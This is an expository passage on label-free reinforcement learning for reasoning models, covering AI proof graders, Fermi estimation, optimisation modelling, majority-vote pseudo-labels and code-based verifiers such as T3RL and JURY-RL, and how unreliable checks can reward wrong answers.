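A model can also grade a proof without translating it into Lean, but early attempts went badly. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then asked two models to grade the same solutions. The grading models gave credit for unjustified steps, and their scores were up to 20 times higher than the experts'.

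Later in 2025 the results improved, but they depended on what the grader was given. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and a marking guide for each problem. Its average scores for different models correlated with the experts' at 0.93 or higher. In a separate test on 1,000 proofs, the graders saw only the problem and the proof, and the most accurate model chose the correct category out of four for just over half of the proofs. The second figure matters more for training, because a training reward acts on each proof separately and an average hides mistakes on single proofs.

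Current models are much better at finding errors in proofs. On 20 November 2026, the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that about eight hours later, readers using several AI models had found problems in it. But approving a proof requires ruling out every flaw, and results from the 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues suggest that this remains much harder than finding the one serious flaw needed to reject it. The benchmark tests translations, not the validity of arguments, but GPT-6 Astra seldom found all the errors when there were several.

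*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a proof grader can become a training signal. The researchers started with about 17,500 competition problems that require proofs, and experts graded a sample of model-written solutions. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps earned 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw earned 0. The training then proceeded as follows:

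1. **Train a grader.** The grader lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score. Its reward is higher the closer the score is to the expert's.
2. **Check the criticism.** A grader can give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. A second model therefore checks whether the reported flaws are real, and its verdict becomes part of the grader's reward.
3. **Train a prover.** The prover writes a proof and an assessment of it. Most of its reward comes from the grader's score for the proof, and the rest from the accuracy of the assessment. Admitting a flaw therefore pays better than hiding it.
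4. **Grade harder proofs.** As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. The system runs the grader many times on each new proof and has the second model check every reported flaw. The results become new training examples for the grader.

The faulty proof about the cubic shows why the second step helps. A grader could correctly give the proof a 0 but criticise something harmless, such as the layout, and a reward based only on the score would encourage that. If the grader instead points out that the factorisation fails at x = 0, the second model can confirm this by calculating that one side is 1 and the other is −1. Checking a specific objection is often easier than finding it. In the experiments, the second model's average rating of the grader's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

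The trained prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a large amount of computation to write and check many attempts, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates.

This training needed no reference answers, but it was not label-free from the start because the first grader learned from expert scores. In the last two rounds, automatic grading replaced the experts entirely. A proof then got full marks if repeated readings found no flaw that the second model confirmed. A mistake missed in every reading would therefore earn the prover full reward, much as a shared wrong answer does in a majority vote.

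## Estimates and modelling choices

How many piano tuners work in Chicago? Hardly anyone knows, but most people can reach a rough figure by combining numbers that are easier to guess. Such questions are called Fermi problems, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for quick estimates of this kind. One attempt in Python:

```
households = 1_000_000
with_piano = 0.05
tunings_per_year = 1
hours_per_tuning = 2
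hours_per_tuner = 2000
print(households * with_piano * tunings_per_year
      * hours_per_tuning / hours_per_tuner)
```

The program prints 50.0. The arithmetic is right, but all five inputs are guesses. A prose solution that starts from the same guesses would also give 50, even if Chicago actually has 500 tuners.

### How the errors combine

Suppose each guess is typically off by a factor of two, in either direction, and the five errors are independent. We multiply and divide the guesses, so logarithms are easier to work with because they turn these operations into addition and subtraction.

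1. An error of a factor of two is ln 2, or about 0.69, on the logarithmic scale.
2. Independent errors partly cancel, so five of them together are typically √5 times as large as one, not five times. That gives 0.69 × √5, or about 1.55.
3. Converting back gives e^1.55, or about 4.7.

The estimate of 50 is therefore typically off by a factor of 4.7, giving a range of about 11 to 235. If all five errors went in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 32. Running the program doesn't remove any of these errors, but looking up the number of households would remove one and lower the typical factor to 4.

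Giving the arithmetic to a calculator can even make a model's estimates worse. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had models list the factors and let a calculator multiply them. The average error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. They explain that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong guess.

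### Averaging and shared bias

If a model's guesses about the share of households that own a piano scatter around the true figure, averaging many estimates brings the result closer to the truth. But if the model consistently uses 20 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent, every estimate is too high by a factor of four, and averaging a thousand of them doesn't correct the error.

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems. They split each answer's error, on a logarithmic scale, into a part common to all of that model's answers to the question and a part that varied from sample to sample. If A is the variance of the common part across questions and B is the variance of the rest, the average of N answers has an error variance of A + B/N, so taking more samples reduces only the second term.

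For the median model, the common part made up 90.6 per cent of the variance, so averaging 30 answers would reduce the total variance by only 9.1 per cent. In the experiments, the typical error of teams of 30 was 1.7 per cent smaller than that of a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, it would have been 74 to 79 per cent smaller.

Letting the models see and revise each other's answers did not help much either. After two rounds, the spread within a team of five had fallen by 93 per cent, but the shared error had barely changed. A reward for agreement would have risen steeply with almost no gain in accuracy.

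These models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning switched off. With one of the two prompts, they had to give the number before the reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 may well have smaller biases, but averaging would not remove those either.

### Scoring an answer that can only be close

A test of estimation has to give credit for near misses. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 Fermi problems from quizzes, websites and competitions, each with a reference answer and a short program that derives it. Their score is 1 for an exact match and falls by a third for every factor of ten:

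score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate / reference)| / 3)

If the reference answer to the piano tuner question were 200, an estimate of 50 would score 0.80, an estimate of 2,000 would score 0.67, and an estimate of 200,000 would score 0.

In 2021, when a fine-tuned model called T5 had to write its own programs without supplied facts, about 80 per cent of the programs ran. Their answers scored only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, while answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22.

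One program scored 0.98 by luck. The model was asked how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment. It multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000, against a reference answer of 85,090. The reference program is also questionable, because it multiplies the number of people airborne worldwide by Europe's share of the Earth, as if planes were spread evenly over land and ocean. A stricter tolerance makes such lucky matches less likely but also rejects sensible estimates.

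A model's stated uncertainty may be unreliable. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99 per cent of the time, but the ranges contained it about 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it barely more often at 99 per cent confidence than at 90. Widening the ranges by an amount calculated from other questions corrected the problem, but that calculation requires known answers to those questions.

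Those were small models from 2024 and 2025. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models of the time on quantities from real datasets and found their estimates about as informative as five samples from the data. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

Without an answer key, there is no reference value for checking whether an estimate is within tolerance. The obvious substitute is the middle of the model's own estimates, but it has the same bias as they do.

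### Two best places for one ambulance station

Chicago has a definite number of piano tuners, even if nobody has counted them. Many practical problems also involve choices that counting would not settle. To describe a situation mathematically, someone has to choose the variables (what a plan can change), the assumptions (what to hold fixed or ignore) and the objective (what makes one plan better than another).

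Suppose a council wants to put one ambulance station on the 10-kilometre road between a village of 900 people and a village of 100. If the station is x kilometres from the larger village, the average distance to a resident is 0.9x + 0.1(10 − x), or 1 + 0.8x. The longest distance is the larger of x and 10 − x.

| Objective | Distance from the larger village | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
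| Shortest average distance | 0 km | 1 km | 10 km |
| Smallest longest distance | 5 km | 5 km | 5 km |
| Shortest average, with nobody over 7 km away | 3 km | 3.4 km | 7 km |

A solver would correctly certify each plan as optimal, because "optimal" refers only to the objective and constraints in the program. A planner could defend all three. The assumptions matter as much as the choice of objective. If people in the smaller village needed ambulances ten times as often, minimising the average trip would move the station to the other end of the road.

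If seven of ten sampled solutions minimised the average distance, a majority-vote reward would train the model to do the same, regardless of what the council wants.

Tests can detect some faults in such programs without an answer key. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, change a number in the problem and check that the result moves in a sensible direction. For example, a larger budget should never make the best plan worse. Their tests flagged no faithful program and caught 56.1 per cent of the main kinds of modelling error. A program that passes may still be wrong, and the tests do not show which objective to use. All three ambulance programs would pass a test that lengthened the road, because none of their results would improve.

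### Training with a solver

Published training methods mostly use problems with one intended formulation. Even for these problems, a solver's report of an optimal solution does not show that the answer is correct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran 6,171 programs written by 11 models for 561 optimisation tasks. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of the programs, but 338 of those solutions had the wrong value, and training that rewarded the "optimal" status would have rewarded them too.

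Comparing the returned value with an answer key works much better on such tasks. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports a manual review of 359 programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash that returned the correct number, of which only four misrepresented the problem. A correct number is therefore good evidence that a program represents the problem faithfully when the problem has a single correct optimum. The ambulance problem does not have one.

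In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with rewards for following the required format, writing code that runs and reaching an optimal value that matches the reference answer. A second stage added a bonus for correct programs that used advanced modelling techniques. The trained model averaged 62.1 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 61.0 per cent for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

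The reference answers in this training came from a language model, which wrote solutions to each problem in ten different roles. A vote then selected one solution, based on agreement about the optimal value, whether the program maximised or minimised, and the numbers of two kinds of variable. This improved on voting by value alone, but a modelling choice shared by most of the ten roles would still have become the reference answer. Two of the ambulance programs, for example, minimise a distance and differ only in which distance they minimise.

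*OR-R1* (Ding, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests label-free training directly. The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 3,000 worked examples, then on benchmark questions with the answers withheld. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for using the correct format, writing code that calls the solver, and matching the most common solver result. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 67.7 per cent. With only 100 worked examples in the first stage, it rose from 59.5 to 65.9 per cent.

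The researchers also tried the rewards separately, in a comparison that started from 66.0 per cent:

| Reward | Average, eight benchmarks | Complex linear problems (MAMO) | Industrial problems (IndustryOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 42.3% | 34.0% |
| Code calls the solver | 67.2% | 52.6% | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 68.0% | 58.3% | 33.0% |
| All three | 70.8% | 66.8% | 37.0% |

Most of the benefit came from one benchmark. On the industrial problems, which are closest to practice, the vote alone did not help, though the result differed from no extra training by only one answer out of 100. The reward for working code raised accuracy without using any information about the right answer, presumably because programs that had failed to run now ran. These results do not show whether the model learned to make better modelling choices, because the benchmarks accept only one optimal value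 per question.

### When competent people disagree

Modelling contests require more than an optimal value. Teams get several pages about a real situation and have to decide what to model, justify their assumptions, do the calculations and interpret the results. *ModelingAgent* (2025) builds a benchmark from 68 past contest problems, and *How Far Are We?* (2026) compares language models with human experts on 97 past problems from a Chinese contest for graduate students.

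Scoring these benchmarks takes judgement. *Sci-Mind* (2026) uses a rubric to grade solutions to 111 contest problems, scoring each solution from 1 to 10 on its analysis, rigour, practicality and discussion of results. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) scores solutions to 18 recent contest problems with a panel and an executable check that tests whether a proposed plan is feasible. For the ambulance station, a feasibility check could confirm that the site is on the road, but every site between the villages would pass.

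Competent analysts can make different modelling choices and get different estimates from the same data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and numbers above 1 mean more red cards for darker-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

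The analysts had reviewed each other's methods before the final reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, so these were not just first drafts. A majority-vote reward would have favoured the twenty teams' result without identifying a mistake in any of the other nine analyses.

In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed this study and disputed the usual reading of it. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study of the same type, they found that the teams had interpreted the question in four different ways, and they blamed the unclear question for the spread of results. On that view, much of the disagreement arose before any statistical analysis, in what would be the translation step in label-free training.

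A clearer question would probably have narrowed the range, but it may not remove such disagreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, no two of 73 teams got the same set of numerical results. The teams' decisions, though recorded in detail, explained less than 2.6 per cent of the variation in the numbers.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a dataset and a hypothesis and let them choose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams, although 86 per cent of the agents' reports passed a review of methods by another AI system. It also reports that changing the agents' underlying model or the persona in the prompt shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed the review.

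*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex were each run 20 times on a question about immigration and social policy. Their estimates stayed close to the human consensus, and their methods were at least as varied as those of human analysts. According to the paper, the risk of bias lies mainly in how agents turn estimates into a verdict. Rerunning the code would reproduce the estimate but would not test the verdict.

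### Forecasts get an answer later

Some estimates that nobody can check today become checkable later. An estimate of how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter depends on uncertain factors, as does an estimate of the number of piano tuners, but Tesla eventually publishes its delivery figure.

Forecasters often give probabilities, and a suitable scoring rule rewards them for reporting what they believe. A common rule gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, where p is the forecast probability. For an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, forecasting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 1 gives 0.30. Hundreds of outcomes are enough to measure a forecaster's skill and overconfidence, but a single outcome is little evidence of either.

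Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) applies this kind of delayed check to AI systems. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them for comparison with the leading bots. On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

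The poor results of small models on Fermi problems therefore do not show what the best systems can do with uncertain quantities. Averaging also seems to work better for forecasts. In a survey after the spring 2025 tournament, Metaculus found that combining several forecasts was among the bot makers' best practices. The formula A + B/N predicts this if a bot's forecasts vary enough between attempts.

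In training, a forecast can be graded against its outcome, so no expert has to write the answer, but the outcome can take months to arrive. This method also requires an event that settles the question, and no such event will reveal the number of piano tuners. If the council builds its ambulance station, it can later check the predicted travel times against records of actual journeys, but those records will not settle whether it should have minimised the average distance or the longest one.

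## How a code-checked reward treats problems it cannot check

A large training set contains both problems that a short program can settle, such as Olivia's bagels, and estimates, figures and modelling questions like the ambulance station. Usually nobody has marked which is which. A training system that relies on executable checks can sort the problems first, or it can have a model write a program for every problem and then decide what to do when a program doesn't settle the problem.

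### Sorting problems into code and prose

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, built a switch that selects code or prose before the model attempts a problem. The model first gives ten probabilities. Some are about the problem, such as whether simple code can express the whole solution and whether rules or data can capture the background knowledge. Others are about the model's ability, such as whether its first program would run without debugging. The tenth is the overall chance that code would be more reliable than prose.

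A small statistical model turns the ten numbers into a choice. The researchers fitted it on problems with known answers, which label-free training does not have. They also tested a version that uses only the tenth number and needs no known answers.

Across 30 benchmarks, either code or prose, but not both, gave the right answer on 24.8 per cent of problems. On those problems, the switch chose correctly 65.3 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Roughly 9 per cent of all problems therefore went to the wrong method when the other would have worked. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and a current one would probably choose better. But a model that fails to account for everyday knowledge when solving a problem will also fail to account for it when rating the problem. The problem about Steve's planks would look ideal for code because it is short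 and consists of two numbers.

Stein and colleagues also had a language model judge whether a program could substantially help solve each problem. The model judged that a program could help with every problem in a multi-step arithmetic set and with none in the sets on sarcasm and film recommendations. Competition mathematics fell in between, with shares of 99.5, 83.5, 41.0 and 30.5 per cent in four groups of problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Gemini's accuracy when answering in prose was 85 per cent on the first group but about 30 per cent on the last two, where programs were least often judged useful.

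A model asked to write a program may not use it to compute the answer. With an ordinary prompt, more than half of Gemini's programs for suitable tasks returned an answer that the model had already worked out. In one example, the question was how many large objects in a picture were in front of one object and behind another. The model reasoned in the program's comments, wrote in the numbers 2 and 1, and had Python add them to get 3. The right answer was 1. If a prose solution had also reached 3, the two answers would have matched, even though Python had checked only the addition.

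Repeated feedback on the code removed up to three quarters of these empty programs. But on tasks that do not suit code, requiring real programs lowered accuracy below that of plain prose.

Earlier work had found that code is not always better. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, 2023) trained models on solutions written as programs and found that programs of medium complexity helped most. Very simple programs were little more than text, and very complex ones were hard to learn from. These differences shrank in the largest model.

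*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 14 kinds of task, all solvable with code. No single method of steering the models towards code worked best. When the task was to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, models that had to write code did no better than models that had to answer in prose.

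The programs help explain why. For the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through orders and operations. GPT-4o-mini guessed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1) and used Python to evaluate the guess, which comes to 13. Both programs ran without error, but only the first searched for a solution, such as (12 − 6) × 4 × 1 = 24.

### T3RL step by step

Liao and colleagues check every problem with a program, without sorting the problems first. Their method, T3RL, changes only the vote in test-time reinforcement learning.

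1. The model samples 64 solutions to a problem, as before.
2. A second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and one solution and writes a short Python program. Its instructions are to recompute the answer from the problem and to use the solution only as a hint.
3. Python runs the program. If the printed result equals the solution's final answer, the solution counts as confirmed.
4. An unconfirmed solution gets one vote and a confirmed solution gets ω votes. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.
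5. Every solution that gives this answer earns a reward of 1, whether or not Python confirmed it.

As a formula, the weight of solution i is

wᵢ = (1 − vᵢ) + ω · vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if Python confirmed the solution and 0 otherwise. If n solutions give an answer and Python confirms c of them, the answer's total is n + (ω − 1)c. With ω = 1 this is the ordinary majority vote. With a very large ω, only confirmed solutions matter.

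The instruction to start from the problem should make the program less dependent on how the solution interprets the problem. But the verifier's input also includes the solution, so the program may repeat the solution's misinterpretation. Both will then give the same wrong answer.

The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024. In the third column of figures, the model being trained was also the verifier. In the last column, the verifier was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model.

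| Model | Untrained | Plain vote | T3RL, own verifier | T3RL, separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The separate verifier scored only 1.7 per cent when it tried AIME on its own, so the gain did not come from adding a model that was better at mathematics. T3RL beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, but most of the gains were small. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 73.0 to 74.6 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so even the rise from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent amounts to one and a half questions.

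The Qwen2.5-Math results need extra caution. Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that these models may have been trained on the benchmarks. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the seven-billion-parameter version completed 54.6 per cent of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8 per cent. The Llama gains in the table are therefore better evidence for T3RL, although they are smaller.

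About half of the five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came from running code. When the verifier judged solutions without Python, accuracy reached 18.3 per cent, and running code added the remaining 2.5 points. When the researchers instead gave Python to the model in training and took a vote on its programs' results, accuracy fell below that of the plain vote. They suggest that coding mistakes were mixed up with reasoning mistakes.

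A verifier can be too weak to help. One with half a billion parameters often copied the solution's answer into a print statement, much like Gemini's empty programs. A small model trained with this verifier averaged 14.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 15.7 per cent when trained with the plain vote.

### Why a poor verifier can still help

The separate verifier classified 73.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions correctly, but most sampled solutions to these problems are wrong, so a verifier can score well by rejecting nearly everything. Gupta and Joshi point to the separate verifier's precision, the share of confirmed solutions that are right, which was only 25 to 39 per cent across three models. Because most of the solutions it confirmed were wrong, it would have been more accurate if it had confirmed none.

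The verifier still improved the vote. The published rates imply that it confirmed correct solutions at more than twice the rate of wrong ones. Wrong solutions also tend to differ from one another in their answers, so their extra votes are spread out, while the extra votes for correct solutions all go to one answer.

This also explains why a moderate weight worked better than a strict filter. A weight of 5 gave the best result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of it. Counting only confirmed solutions was less reliable because it discards every correct solution the verifier failed to confirm and chooses the answer from the remaining solutions, which are mostly wrong.

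Liao and colleagues obtained a much larger gain on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different," the verifier writes the two statements as constraints, and Z3 finds that A is a knave and B is a knight. Accuracy rose from 52.1 per cent before training to 78.5 per cent with T3RL, but fell to 48.6 per cent with the plain vote.

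The puzzles show that the method is not limited to arithmetic, but they suit a solver unusually well because the text states every rule and a few symbols can express them all. The mathematics benchmarks also largely suit a solver, since every problem has an answer that a program can in principle compute. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about training sets in which many problems have no answer that a program can compute.

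### Drop it, vote on it or fail it

A training system can treat an unchecked problem in three ways.

**Dropping the problem** means it has no effect on the model. This avoids rewarding a wrong answer, but it wastes the time spent sampling solutions, and the model learns nothing from that kind of problem.

T3RL automatically falls back on the majority vote when Python confirms no solution. Each solution then gets one vote, and the winning answer earns a reward of 1, the same as an answer with 60 confirmations, so the update does not reflect that the check failed.

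The fallback to a vote needs final answers that software can compare. According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), two programs can look unrelated and still do the same thing, so a vote on code has to compare what the programs do when run. Software can't compare two essays or two proofs by running them.

**The reward can count an unconfirmed solution as failed.** If every solution gets 0, the result is the same as dropping the problem. The result differs when the check fails for only some of the solutions. Suppose eight solutions give the right answer, but Python can confirm only the two that reached it by calculation. If confirmed solutions get 1 and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six have −0.25. The update makes the six correct solutions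 less likely because a program could not reproduce their reasoning.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly compared ways to reward answers that could not be verified in label-free training. Their system takes a vote among eight solutions, translates the question and the winning answer into Lean, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1. If not, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or search may have failed. The researchers tested several rewards for this case, including their own, ResZero. The table gives the average scores for each reward on nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general tasks.

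| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no Lean | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean, otherwise zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that falling back on the vote is worse than voting without Lean at all, but their own definitions make this hard to believe. Solutions with the most popular answer earn 1 when Lean finds a proof, and the fallback also gives them 1 when it doesn't. The reward is therefore identical to a plain majority vote, and the first and third rows should differ only by chance. They differ by as much as seven points, which must reflect variation between training runs or some other difference in the set-up. ResZero leads a zero reward by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, which is weak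 evidence that ResZero is better.

When the most popular answer has no proof, ResZero gives it a slightly negative reward and scores each remaining solution by how common its answer is among the remaining solutions. In the paper's worked example, four of eight solutions give answer a, three give b and one gives c. If Lean cannot prove a, each a solution gets −0.025, each b solution about +0.108 and the c solution −0.225. The rewards add up to zero but differ, so the problem still affects the update.

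This makes sense if a missing proof usually means a wrong answer. The training problems suited that assumption, since Lean statements for a similar set of 500 compiled 95.4 per cent of the time, but the full check still missed 12 per cent of the correct answers in training. On AIME 2025 the translator produced a usable statement for only 66.7 per cent of problems. The researchers call failed translations conservative errors because they never lead to a reward for an unproved majority answer. But in the example above, b earns a positive reward even though it is also unproved. For a problem that Lean cannot express, ResZero would push the model away from its most common answer without any evidence that the answer is wrong.

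Other methods take the strength of the vote into account. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes one that rewards the most common answer only when agreement is high, and otherwise only marks some answers as probably wrong. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives less weight to votes that another round of sampling might have reversed. Both guard against narrow or accidental majorities, but neither would flag a misreading that most solutions share, because it produces a large and stable majority.

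### How dropping problems changes the training mix

Dropping looks like the cautious choice, but it changes what the model practises. The figures in this illustration are invented.

| Kind of problem | Share of training set | Coverage | Share of training signal after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations with all facts in the text | 40% | 0.9 | 64% |
| Word problems that need everyday knowledge | 30% | 0.5 | 27% |
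| Problems with a figure | 20% | 0.2 | 7% |
| Estimates and modelling questions | 10% | 0.1 | 2% |

The last column is each share multiplied by its coverage, then divided by the sum of those products. Of every 100 problems, the system can check 36 calculations, 15 word problems, 4 figure problems and 1 estimate or modelling question. Calculations therefore make up 36 of the 56 checkable problems, or 64 per cent. Estimates and modelling questions fall from a tenth of the training set to less than a fiftieth of the signal.

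Falling back on the vote would restore the original shares, but 44 of every 100 problems would then depend on the vote alone. Among estimates and modelling questions, nine in ten would.

The 64 per cent figure assumes that every checked problem contributes equally. If the model already solves most of the calculation problems every time, those problems add nothing to the update, and the calculations' share of the signal will be lower. Some training algorithms deliberately filter out such problems, as Gupta and Joshi mention.

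The Omni-MATH figures suggest how strong the effect could be within mathematics. If a training set had equal numbers of problems from the four groups, and a system could check exactly the problems that suit a program, the first group would supply 39 per cent of the signal and the fourth only 12 per cent.

In the invented example, counting each checked modelling question nine times as heavily as each checked calculation would restore the balance between the two kinds. But the one modelling question in ten that a program can check is probably the one most like a calculation, so giving it extra weight would not teach the model much about the other nine.

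### How confirmations can overturn a correct vote

Selection can also happen among the solutions to one problem. In the problem about Steve's planks, the right answer is eight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 64 solutions give eight and 24 give ten. Suppose also that the verifier usually writes the obvious program, which prints 10 and so confirms the solutions that give ten and rejects those that give eight.

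| | Eight (right) | Ten (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 40 | 24 |
| Confirmed by Python | 4 | 20 |
| Votes at weight 1 | 40 | 24 |
| Votes at weight 2 | 44 | 44 |
| Votes at weight 5 | 56 | 104 |

At weight 5, the right answer gets 36 + 4 × 5 = 56 votes, counting 36 unconfirmed solutions and 4 confirmed ones. The wrong answer gets 4 + 20 × 5 = 104. A plain vote would reward the 40 correct solutions, but T3RL would reward the 24 wrong ones. Any weight above 2 gives this result, and so does counting only confirmed solutions.

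In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, the verifier confirmed correct solutions more often than wrong ones, but here it confirms 10 per cent of the correct solutions and 83 per cent of the wrong ones. A verifier can do well on average and still confirm wrong solutions more often than correct ones on one type of problem, if the easiest program to write leaves out the fact that decides the answer. Tests on AIME would not reveal this, because AIME questions rarely depend on such facts.

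How often this happens in real training is unknown. With T3RL, the extra votes changed the pseudo-label on 5.4 per cent of AIME 2024 questions, 10.8 per cent of AMC questions (from another American competition) and 12.9 per cent of MATH-500 questions. The gains in accuracy suggest most of these changes improved the label, but the rates do not separate corrections from new mistakes.

JURY-RL could fail on the planks in a similar way. The vote would propose eight, but if the Lean translation described only the total length of wood, the system would find no proof of eight, and ResZero would give a positive reward to ten.

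An overturned vote is harder to notice than a dropped problem. A training system can count the problems it drops and report the number of each kind, but it would record the planks problem as a success, with 24 solutions confirmed by Python.

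## What models learn when only checkable problems are rewarded

If a training system drops every problem that Python can't check, most of the training signal comes from calculations, as in the invented mix above. Does the model also get better at the other things people will ask it about, or does it get worse?

Almost all the evidence comes from training with answer keys, so applying it to label-free training is an inference, though it seems a fair one for short runs. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that a vote and an answer key produce from the same sampled solutions. On five models, the expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. Two rewards that move a model the same way should also have similar side effects. However, the comparison covers only single updates on mathematics problems that have answers. Over nine training steps, the vote's errors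 added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tests the inference directly. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 7,500 competition problems, with rewards based on either the answer key, a vote among seven sampled solutions, or the model's "self-certainty", a measure of how confidently it predicts each next word. They then tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whether its responses to everyday requests beat another model's. The table gives percentages.

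| Reward in training | MATH-500 | Predicting a program's output | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 34.1 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 29.9 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 41.6 | 7.1 |

The vote and the key had nearly the same effect on everyday requests. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from one small 2024 model that still lost more than nine in ten comparisons. The tests also included no questions with missing information, which matter most later in this section.

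### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Training on mathematics usually differs from training on conversation in both the questions and the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Every run used the same algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

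The prompts came from competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, and chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from comparing the final answer with a reference answer or from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences that scores the whole response without a reference answer. In the table, HumanEval is a programming test and Arena-Hard is a second set of open-ended requests.

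| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Reference answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
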